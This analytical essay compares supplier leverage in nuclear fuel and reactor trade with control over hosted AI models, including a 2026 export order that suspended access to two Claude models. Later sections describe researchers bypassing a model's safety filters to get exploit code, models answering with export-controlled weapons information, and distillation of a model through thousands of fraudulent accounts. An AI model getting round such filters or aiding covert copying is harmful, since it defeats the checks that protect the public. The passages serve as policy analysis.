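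However, the promise does not help them find it. Nor does it remove material from the country or give foreigners control of the reactors. If the Emirates changed its mind, the United States could end nuclear cooperation and ask for its exports back. That threat matters because the Korean-built Barakah reactors contain American technology. The promise therefore relies on the same commercial dependence that gives fuel suppliers influence.

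It also came from a country that had no enrichment plant to give up. Taiwan, the other country to sign, had already dropped reprocessing under American pressure. Governments that want to keep the option open are the least likely to agree, so the two signatories' compliance is weak evidence of what the clause would do elsewhere.

Miller argues that Washington should stop demanding the "gold standard" clause. Buyers can get reactors from Russia and other suppliers that do not ask for such a promise, and the United States has less influence each time it loses a sale. Miller would rely on quiet diplomacy and the threat of sanctions. Some American officials were also uneasy about the clause. Cleary quotes Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, who disliked the term "gold standard" because she thought it belittled the rest of American policy. Miller's advice makes sense for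 a buyer that depends on the United States in other ways, as South Korea did. With other buyers, Washington would give up a clear legal limit for influence that may be slight.

### Separating one kind of control from another

The effect of fuel supply or take-back is hard to isolate because few countries had similar alliances, inspections and military threats but different contracts. The United States was often a country's reactor supplier, its military protector and the main advocate of inspections. Eastern European countries bought their reactors and fuel from the Soviet Union, which also dominated their alliance.

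Researchers have put more effort into measuring other influences on weapons programmes than into measuring supplier control. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, classified potential nuclear states by the threat they faced, their power relative to their adversaries and their protection from allies. Fuel contract terms are much harder to code across dozens of countries, partly because governments keep them secret, as Russia and Iran did.

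Even the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is disputed. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether statistics can isolate it. The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of trade because suppliers have used trade to promote the treaty. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, uses case studies to argue that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join, which gave them more to lose if they later decided to build a bomb. If so, the reactor trade deserves some of the credit for inspections, and a model that holds treaty membership constant will not capture that contribution.

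Akkuyu, the first build-own-operate nuclear plant, has yet to start operating, so there is no track record to show whether foreign ownership prevents proliferation.

Take-back has a longer history, and its decline in the 1990s offers a rough test. Finland and several Eastern European countries began keeping their spent fuel, including the plutonium in it. Yet Miller lists Finland, Bulgaria, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia among the countries that had nuclear power and had not pursued weapons by 2009. By then, something other than take-back must have been enough to restrain them. All of them remained under international inspection, had no reprocessing plants and joined the European Union, so their experience is a poor guide to a country like Iran.

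## How customers became dependent on reactor suppliers, and how some got out

In 1977 Taiwanese officials felt they had to accept American demands because the United States controlled the fuel for their reactors. Ukraine likewise depended on Russia for reactor fuel in 2000, but by 2018 it was running a Russian-designed reactor entirely on fuel from the American company Westinghouse.

A customer may depend on its supplier for more than fuel. In *Nuclear energy and international relations*, Siddi and Silvan argue that ideas developed for oil and gas don't always fit the nuclear trade, because each stage of the nuclear supply chain has its own leading suppliers and creates its own kind of dependence. For instance, a country that stops buying Russian fuel may still need Russian spare parts.

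### What a reactor's owner depends on

Fuel design ties a customer to the company that designed its reactor. Russia's VVER reactors use hexagonal fuel assemblies, while most Western light-water reactors use square ones. Another manufacturer has to design assemblies that can operate beside the Russian ones in the same core, often without the original maker's data.

Enrichment is easier to buy elsewhere, because a fuel factory can use uranium from any enricher that delivers the right grade, but spare capacity is limited. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU outlines measures end Russian gas oil imports end 2027*, the European Commission did not expect a new European enrichment installation before 2027. It expected new plants for conversion, the step that turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges need, only in the early 2030s. The American company Centrus expects to add enrichment capacity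 in Ohio in 2029.

A reactor needs maintenance for as long as it operates, which may be 60 years. The European Commission acknowledged that the EU's nuclear industry still relied on Russia for some spare parts and servicing. Other firms can make many of these parts, but regulators have to approve the ones that matter for safety.

A customer can owe its reactor supplier money for decades after construction ends. Russian loans cover about $11.4 billion, or 90 per cent, of the cost of the $12.65 billion Rooppur plant in Bangladesh. A loan that large also makes the lender dependent on the borrower. After Western sanctions cut major Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment network, Bangladesh could not make its interest payments on time. Russia at first refused payment in Chinese renminbi, then agreed in April 2023 to accept the equivalent of $300 million that way, according to CSIS's *The Geopolitics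 of Russia’s Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War* (2026).

A country new to nuclear power also needs the supplier's engineers until it has trained its own. China has a large nuclear industry and needs much less help. It pays for its Russian reactors itself, builds everything except the section that houses the reactor, runs the plants, and will make their fuel under a Russian licence, according to OSW's *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports*.

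| Dependence on | How long it lasts | What replacing the supplier takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel design | Until a regulator licenses another maker's fuel | 2 to 18 years, depending on earlier testing |
| Enrichment | The length of the contract | A new contract, or several years if other enrichers have no spare capacity |
| Maintenance and parts | The life of the reactor | Approved substitutes, part by part |
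| Debt | The term of the loan, often decades | Refinancing or early repayment |
| Staff | Several years for a newcomer | Training and licensing local crews |

### Rosatom's share of the market

Rosatom claims nearly 90 per cent of the world's nuclear technology exports. OSW counters that Rosatom was building 22 reactors in seven countries at the end of 2025, about a third of the 60 to 70 under construction worldwide. But OSW's comparison includes reactors that countries are building for themselves, above all China. These make up most of the reactors Rosatom isn't building, so it could still dominate exports.

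Rosatom's counts of reactors are harder to defend. TASS repeats the company's figure of 41 units in 11 countries. But in August 2026 Rosatom's head, Likhachev, told President Putin that it was building 28 units in nine countries and had agreements for another 17 (Aris, 2026, *Rosatom is building 28 reactors abroad and negotiating 50 more*). The 41 must therefore include reactors that are not yet under construction. Even 28 is well above the 20 or so that CSIS counted in February. Part of the gap may be because Likhachev included small reactors and because construction in Uzbekistan formally began in June.

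According to CSIS, Uzbekistan was the only country to sign a new construction contract with Rosatom in the four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Rosatom's sales of enrichment have held up better. Utilities buy enrichment in separative work units, which measure the effort of separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. In 2025 Russia provided 22.6 per cent of the units delivered to EU utilities, down from 23.6 per cent the year before, according to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Market observatory*. Russian deliveries rose by 12 per cent, but total deliveries rose by 17 per cent. Russia also provided 24 per cent of the EU's conversion and 16 per cent of its natural uranium.

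According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), Russia accounted for 26 per cent of the enrichment that American reactor owners bought in 2025. The share was 17 per cent a decade earlier. A ban on Russian uranium imports took effect in August 2024, but the law allows waivers until the end of 2027.

### Measuring how much a country depends on Russia

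Researchers who catalogued Rosatom's foreign business at the time of the 2022 invasion found 73 projects in 29 countries. They measured dependence in two ways. The first was the share of a country's projected 2040 electricity that Russian-built reactors would supply if every planned reactor went ahead and ran at about 80 per cent of capacity. The second was a score for how close the cooperation was. A memorandum of understanding counted as 0.1 and a working power plant as 1, and each type of cooperation was counted once, regardless of the number of reactors.

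On the first measure, Russian-supplied reactors would produce 111 per cent of the electricity Armenia was forecast to use. The figure was 42 per cent for Hungary, 37 for Bulgaria, 34 for Belarus, 20 for Uzbekistan and 12 for Bangladesh. It was between 6 and 10 per cent for Turkey, Egypt and Iran. China and India cooperated closely with Russia but would get less than 1 and 3 per cent of their electricity from it respectively, so they could lose the reactors without much harm.

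These figures hold only if the planned reactors are built, and some plans have changed. Hungary did begin building two more Russian reactors in early 2026, but Kazakhstan, after choosing Rosatom for its first plant in 2025, picked a Chinese company to lead the next two.

The electricity measure also counts a Russian-built reactor as equally dependent on Russia no matter who supplies its fuel. That was a reasonable simplification in 2022, when the EU's VVER operators bought nearly all their fuel assemblies from Russia. It now overstates Bulgaria's dependence, because by April 2026 Westinghouse fuel made up half the core of one of the country's two reactors.

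### Eighteen years in Ukraine

Ukraine and the United States agreed in 2000 to develop an alternative to Russian fuel, and Westinghouse began designing it the next year. In 2005 operators put six test assemblies into the third reactor at the South Ukraine plant. The assemblies stayed there for four fuel cycles, until 2010, and operators examined them after each cycle. In early 2010 operators loaded a first batch of 42 assemblies, about a quarter of a core, into the same reactor.

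Rosatom offered Ukraine a substantial discount, and in June 2010 the state nuclear company Energoatom signed a long-term contract with Rosatom's fuel subsidiary TVEL, according to World Nuclear News' *More Westinghouse fuel for Ukraine*.

Two years later, operators rearranging the fuel found scratches on several Westinghouse assemblies and damage to their grids, the frames that hold the fuel rods apart. Energoatom blamed manufacturing defects, while Westinghouse blamed loading mistakes. Nuclear Engineering International, in an account close to Westinghouse's own, traced the damage to contact with the Russian assemblies, which were stiffer and had bent in use. Hexagonal assemblies are more likely to catch on one another than square ones. No fuel rods failed, but the regulator refused to allow new assemblies of that design.

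Westinghouse strengthened the grids, reshaped the parts that could catch and worked out a safer loading order. The first batch of redesigned fuel went in without damage in March 2015, after Russia's annexation of Crimea had made the project more urgent. In July 2018 South Ukraine 3 became the first reactor in Ukraine to run without any Russian fuel, as World Nuclear News' *South Ukraine 3 fully loaded with Westinghouse fuel* reported. By then, six of the country's 15 reactors were using some Westinghouse fuel.

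Not all of the 18 years were technically necessary. Designing and manufacturing the test assemblies took about five years, and testing them took another five. The damage then delayed the work by three years. The last three years, from 2015 to 2018, were close to the minimum for an operator that already has a licensed design, because it replaces only about a quarter of the core at each refuelling.

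Ukraine changed its reactor fuel supplier, although Aris calls a reactor a 60-year fuel contract with "a supplier the buyer cannot change". Ukraine had started the switch 14 years before it urgently needed it.

### The EU's Russian-designed reactors

A second fuel supplier survives only if customers keep buying from it, even when the first one is cheaper. Finland had a non-Russian supplier long before Ukraine did, but lost it. In 1998 the British company BNFL delivered test assemblies for the smaller VVER-440 reactors at Loviisa, and between 2001 and 2007 the plant received seven batches of non-Russian fuel. Westinghouse, which BNFL had bought, then failed to win new orders and left the VVER-440 business. The Czech plant at Temelín also began with Westinghouse fuel and switched to TVEL about a decade later.

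The earlier work made it easier to switch again. Loviisa's owner, Fortum, signed a contract with Westinghouse in November 2022 and loaded the first batch in 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome signs VVER-440 fuel agreement with EU utilities*. Other plants could draw on Ukraine's experience. By the end of 2025 every VVER operator in the EU had a contract for non-Russian fuel, as World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* reported. Having a contract is still some way from having the fuel in the reactor, as Westinghouse's own summary from April 2026 makes clear:

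| Plant | Progress with Westinghouse fuel by April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Loviisa, Finland | In use in one reactor since 2024 |
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | In use in one reactor since 2024, now half the core |
| Temelín and Dukovany, Czech Republic | First batches delivered in 2025, awaiting licences |
| Mochovce, Slovakia | Licensing under way |
| Paks, Hungary | Contract signed in November 2025, licensing under way |

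The French company Framatome is the other alternative, but for now it needs Russian help. It has orders for VVER fuel from Bulgaria, Slovakia and Hungary but no fully licensed design of its own, so it plans to make the Russian design at Lingen in Germany, using licences and technology from TVEL. Digges (2026) reports in *Germany wants independence from Russian nuclear fuel, using Rosatom as a bridge* that the state of Lower Saxony approved the plan in July on strict conditions. Rosatom's staff must generally stay out, and outside experts must check Russian hardware and software. The environmental group BUND has sued to stop it.

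Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear expert at Bellona, expects Framatome to need several more years to complete and test its own design. He thinks the Lingen plan would leave customers dependent in a less obvious way. He is right to distinguish where the factory is from who controls the technology, because some components would still come from Russia, and TVEL could hold up production in Germany by refusing to supply them.

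Utilities have also built up uranium stocks. The Euratom Supply Agency estimates that EU utilities own enough for more than three reloads on average, and that all have enough for at least one. Three reloads would keep a reactor running for years, but much of this uranium has not yet been made into fuel. A VVER operator whose only licensed fuel manufacturer is Russian could not use its natural uranium without Russian help.

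### Finland's cancelled reactor

A customer can leave a supplier most easily before construction begins. In 2013 Finland agreed to have Rosatom build a reactor on the Hanhikivi peninsula, which was due to start operating in 2024. After repeated delays, construction had not begun when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That May the Finnish project company, Fennovoima, terminated the contract.

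Fennovoima said it ended the project because of Rosatom's delays and the greater risk of supply disruption since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. CSIS attributes the decision to concern about sovereignty and national security. Both explanations are credible, since the project was badly late before the war but Fennovoima only ended it after the invasion.

At Hanhikivi, Finland lost years of planning and a future source of power, but no existing electricity supply. At Loviisa, where two Russian-designed reactors were running, a sudden break with the supplier would have reduced Finland's electricity supply, so Fortum introduced the new fuel in stages. Turkey is in a harder position at Akkuyu than Finland was at Hanhikivi, because the first reactor is nearly finished and Rosatom owns it.

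### Whether Russia has used nuclear supply as a weapon

Russia's gas company, Gazprom, deliberately cut deliveries to Europe from 2021. The Kremlin has not ordered Rosatom to do the same with nuclear fuel, according to OSW, although Russian officials have raised the possibility.

The closest thing to an exception came in November 2024, when Russia responded to the American import ban by announcing limits on enriched uranium exports to the United States. OSW calls the limits "a dead letter", and Russia's larger share of American purchases in 2025 supports that. In November 2026 Likhachev said that supplies to the United States continued on the same scale as before, according to Interfax's *Лихачев сообщил о сохранении прежних параметров поставок урана в США* (2026).

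One explanation is that Russia is protecting Rosatom's reputation. Likhachev promised the same month that Rosatom would be the last to stop meeting its obligations to European customers, according to Век's *Росатом продолжит поставки ядерного топлива в Европу и не откажется от обязательств* (2026). Breaking that promise would put much business at risk, since Russia earned $2.7 billion from enriched uranium exports in 2023 and Rosatom values its foreign orders at more than $200 billion. Cutting off one customer could frighten many others who are considering a 60-year commitment.

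The other explanation is that Russia is keeping the threat in reserve. Forum Energii's *Anatomy of Dependence* warns that relying on Rosatom leaves the EU open to blackmail. The European Commission accuses Russia of having "continuously used existing energy supply as a weapon", though the clear cases involve gas.

Russia may also have gained from this dependence without threatening anyone. Siddi and Silvan note that Western sanctions largely spared Rosatom, partly because some Western countries needed its fuel and services. Germany supports EU sanctions on Russia's nuclear industry but cannot get enough other members to agree. Hungary got a full exemption for its new Russian reactors in June 2024 and in return dropped its opposition to restrictions on Russian liquefied gas.

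Cutting off nuclear fuel also puts pressure on a customer slowly. A reactor with one spare reload can run for two years or more, whereas a gas cut in winter can hurt within days. A government that wanted quick concessions would cut gas, so Russia's restraint with uranium is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks.

Concern for its reputation as a supplier explains Russia's restraint toward European customers since 2022 somewhat better than a plan to save its leverage for a crisis. Russia's hold on the EU's VVER operators was strongest in early 2022 and has weakened each time an alternative fuel was licensed. If Moscow was waiting for a crisis, it let its leverage shrink while Europe was arming Ukraine. Countries that have Russian loans and no second fuel supplier, such as Bangladesh, have less reason to feel safe, because Russia's restraint toward them has not been tested by a comparable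 quarrel.

### Fuel banks

Governments have tried to ease customers' fears by storing enriched uranium for emergencies. The IAEA owns one reserve, which has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, since the end of 2019. Donors, including several governments and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gave about $150 million to set it up. Russia keeps the other reserve, of 120 tonnes, at Angarsk in Siberia under a 2010 agreement with the IAEA.

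To buy from the Kazakh bank, a country must have lost its supply through exceptional circumstances and be unable to replace it on the market or through another government. It must have IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA must have found no diversion of the country's declared material, and the IAEA's board must have no open questions about its safeguards. The buyer pays the market price in advance, which lets the IAEA restock. Angarsk has similar conditions, and Russia has undertaken to deliver the uranium there when the IAEA's director general decides to release it.

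No country appears to have drawn on either reserve, although a guarantee can reassure buyers without being used. There is little sign that the reserves have persuaded governments to give up enrichment. The Emirates made their promise not to enrich uranium in 2009, before either reserve existed, and Iran kept enriching after both had opened.

The reserves are also small. A 1,000-megawatt reactor uses about 22 tonnes of fuel a year, so the Kazakh bank could supply one for about four years. EU reactors loaded 1,795 tonnes in 2025, and the two reserves combined would have lasted them six weeks.

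Both reserves hold uranium as uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment, so a customer still needs a factory to turn it into fuel assemblies for its reactor. When the Angarsk reserve opened in 2010, most VVER operators could have taken the uranium only to TVEL. A customer in a dispute with Moscow would also have had to trust Russia to release the uranium.

India made its own fuel assemblies for Tarapur, so it could have used the uranium, but it would not have qualified because it kept some of its plants closed to inspectors.

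## Access to AI models hosted by the supplier

A supplier that hosts an AI model can refuse any request, so a company that rents access can lose the use of the model immediately. India, by contrast, kept its Tarapur nuclear plant running for years after American fuel deliveries stopped.

### What happens to a request

Suppose a bank in Brazil wants to use an American company's model to look for faults in the bank's software. The bank opens an account, gives its name and payment details, and receives a key, a secret string of characters that it includes with every request. The supplier can tell from the key which account a request came from, but not which employee typed it or whether the account holder has passed the key to someone else.

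The supplier also decides which countries to serve. It can check a customer's billing address and the network address of each request, and ask who owns the customer. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, barred companies whose majority owners are in China or other places it does not serve, even if the companies operate elsewhere. In Senate testimony for Anthropic that December, Chhabra (2025) cited the company's new rules as an example of putting national security first.

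Suppliers have had less reason to record their customers' nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), the Commerce Department office that controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, advised that a company selling computing over the internet did not have to ask for it.

Next, a classifier, which is a smaller AI system, checks the request for dangerous uses. Suppliers also run classifiers on the model's answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company sets its classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking ability. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, because doing so also catches some disguised harmful requests. When it blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

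If the classifier lets the request through, the model runs, but it may still decline because its developers have trained it to refuse some requests. The bank receives text and never receives the weights. If the supplier replaces the model with a new version, the bank can tell only from a notice or a change in the answers.

The supplier may also keep a log of customers' use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company holds Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study attempts to get around the safeguards, a policy that carries "real costs" with customers. A foreign company would therefore hold a month of the Brazilian bank's questions, which might include the bank's own source code.

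| Stage | What the supplier can check | What the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, payment details, ownership | Refuse, suspend or close the account |
| Location | Network address, billing country | Block a country or region |
| Request | The text of the question | Refuse it or use a weaker model |
| Model | Its own tests of the model | Retrain, replace or withdraw it |
| Answer | The text of the answer | Stop it before the customer sees it |
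| Log | Patterns over days or weeks | Tighten the filters or close the account |

A fuel supplier decides whether to continue supply every year or so, when the next reload is due, while a company that hosts a model can decide at every request. The company can also refuse a bank's questions about hacking and still answer its questions about tax law. A nuclear supplier cannot make a similar separation, because reactor fuel produces plutonium as it generates electricity.

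### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same model, which the company says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was released to the public with the strictest filters the company had ever used. The US government had helped to test them. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had also approved the release.

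Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, a report by Cyber Security News, the order covered sending a model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. The restrictions also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

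The order took effect immediately. It also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian on a work visa in Ohio, so blocking foreign network addresses would not have satisfied it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. It did so within hours of the letter, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's older models kept working.

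The letter gave as its legal reason an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but it did not include the evidence. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

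The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the letter and how serious the bypass was. An administration official said the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws it exposed minor.

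Anthropic's view depends on a distinction between kinds of bypass, or "jailbreak". A minor one gets an answer that the filters block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. Anthropic classified Amazon's discovery as minor. It ran the same exploit task on eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded.

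If those tests are right, Amazon had found a weakness in Fable's filters but had not reached the abilities they were meant to contain. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they can't show what a more determined attacker might have done with the same method. Still, the government offered the public nothing comparable. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since a strong filter may still be too weak for a very capable model, but outsiders could not check.

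### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Fortune (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the government could change it "at any time".

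A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Also on 30 June, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

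| From | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, evening | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | General public | Approved American organisations, with talks on wider access |

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but flags more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Foreign customers had no part in these talks, and when they regained access, the product was slightly more likely to refuse routine debugging. Those who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there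 too.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to Gizmodo, its complaint said that each day without Fable 5 "sidelines its engineers" and erodes its ability to survive. This probably overstates the harm. Fable had been on sale for just over three days when customers lost access, so Legion must have managed without it the week before, and its competitors lost it too. But the complaint shows how quickly a company can build its work around a model hosted by its supplier.

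### What crosses the border when the weights stay at home

American law lets the government control exports of goods, software and technology. When someone in Brazil sends Fable a question and gets an answer, it is not obvious that Anthropic has exported any of these.

Rozenshtein points out that the weights would be the easiest to regulate because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them alone would restrict foreign employees who work with them and would not affect ordinary users.

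Lutnick's letter treated use of the model as an export, which contradicted earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security. In 2009 the bureau had advised that a company selling computing power over the internet was providing a service and shipping nothing to the user. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers run remotely. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on this advice, which was still on the bureau's website.

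The letter's treatment of foreigners inside the United States posed another problem. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule requires an actual release, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the bureau's 2016 statement that potential access alone is not one. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

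Commerce's best reply is that a rival can collect enough of a model's answers to train an imitation, so that use of the model eventually gives the technology away. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can sometimes recover ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. This is a good answer on the wording of the rules, but Commerce has a stronger case on the facts, because laboratories do copy models this way. Copying takes a great many answers, however, so the argument would justify limits on bulk use much better than a ban on foreigners asking even one question.

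The House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap, the *Remote Access Security Act*, on 12 January 2026. It would let the Commerce Department control a foreigner's use of American technology over a network if that use could pose a serious risk to national security. Critics of the June order took the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power. But one chamber's vote is weak evidence of what an older law means, and the bureau's own letters are stronger evidence.

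The order was also much broader than its stated reason. The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of American allies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked for the order's factual basis. They also asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and given the public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee that this kind of letter did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets.

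The legal case for the order looks weak, at least for a ban this wide. That did not help customers on 12 June, because Anthropic complied the same evening. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued.

### Answers as exports

In its 2014 opinion, the bureau found no export of software but said there "may be export of technology" when a foreign user gets results back. An AI model's answer can contain technical information, and American law controls some of that information regardless of who writes it.

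Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing export rules already apply to AI outputs containing controlled technical information. The State Department controls technical data about weapons, and the Commerce Department controls information needed to develop, produce or use many civilian items with military uses. Both sets of rules apply whether a person or a machine produced the information, and a usable plan for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous in either case.

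The Law Reform Institute, which did the research behind the article, tested public models from four leading American developers with help from a specialist in the weapons rules. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to trick the models. They did not build anything from the answers, so the test does not show that all of the information was correct.

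The rules exempt published information, and models learn largely from public text, so many answers should be exempt. Others may not be, because a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and a private reply to one user is not a publication. The article concludes that the company running the model is the exporter, since it decides who gets access and what filters to use. The company could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

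A company in that position would struggle to comply. A specialist may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the result depends on who receives it. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. A hosted model answers in seconds, and its operator often doesn't know the user's nationality. Refusing every question that touches on a controlled subject would also block help with much ordinary engineering work.

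The article recommends strict rules for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere, taking into account what foreign models can already provide. That seems more workable than checking every answer, because filters can look for a short list of dangerous subjects, as Anthropic's classifiers do for hacking. A rule limited to answers on those subjects would not affect a foreign accountant's use of the model. For the worst cases, the government also has the power to require a licence. Under the 2009 advice, a company that knows its computing service will directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons may need one even though it exports nothing.

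A nuclear exporter knows what is in a fuel assembly before it applies for an export licence, but a company that hosts a model would be applying before the model has generated the text to be exported.

### Licensing without a licensing law

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 12 June, the Commerce Department stopped Fable.

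OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6 that month. At the government's request, it first released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and the administration agreed to a wide launch on about 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic made such requests hard to refuse. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, came to much the same conclusion.

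Kessler gave them some support in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order. He also described the restrictions on Anthropic as a step towards objective standards for all developers, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026).

"Licensing" fairly describes how the largest American developers now have to plan, though no statute creates a licence. A developer that ignores a request risks an export order on the day of its launch. The order might not survive in court, but the developer would lose weeks of sales while contesting it. An article on the executive order in Just Security predicted that the courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without a basis in statute, but the whole dispute in June was over in 18 days.

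The government finished the framework at the end of July and has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued to see it. On 30 October the government told the group that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations.

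Without the framework's text, a foreign customer can't tell which models it covers or how the government chooses the "trusted partners" who get them first. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that outsiders don't know whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. India had many complaints about the American law that ended its fuel deliveries in 1980, but Congress had published the law's conditions and given India up to two years to meet them.

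### Disguised accounts and distillation

A supplier can enforce its rules about customers only if it knows who its customers are. Someone in a country the supplier does not serve can buy access through a reseller elsewhere or open accounts under false names, and so look like an ordinary customer in a permitted country. The supplier can look for and close accounts that share payment details or act in coordination, but the people behind them can open more.

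Some of these customers want to copy the model. They can do this by distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of questions and training a second model to give similar answers. Laboratories distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. An outsider can use the same method to imitate the original's behaviour without obtaining its weights. The copy is usually weaker, but its owner can run it anywhere, and it may lack the original's filters or refusals.

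In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop them. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports tighter controls on China, so it had an interest in publicising the figure. But the count covers only the activity Anthropic detected, so the true total may be higher. In July the White House made a similar accusation against Moonshot while defending open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

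Distillation, which means training an imitation of a hosted model on its answers, is the closest a customer can come to stockpiling. The customer can keep running the imitation after a cut-off, but needs chips, skilled staff and millions of answers collected beforehand. The Brazilian bank has none of these, so a cut-off would force it back to its old methods the same evening.

Distillation also resembles plutonium production in that normal use of the product leaves the customer with material for something the supplier did not mean to sell. Spent fuel is easier to control, because a supplier can try to take it back but has no way to recover a file of a model's answers.

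### Comparison with plant ownership and fuel supply

| | Plant ownership: Akkuyu | Fuel supply: Tarapur | Hosted access: Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier holds | The company that will run the plant | The next load of fuel | The weights and the machines |
| Cut-off time | Minutes, once a reactor is running | 30 to 35 months in June 1980 | Hours from the government's letter |
| What the customer could keep | The plant, if the host country seized it, and any fuel there | The reactor and about 200 tons of American fuel | Answers it had already received |
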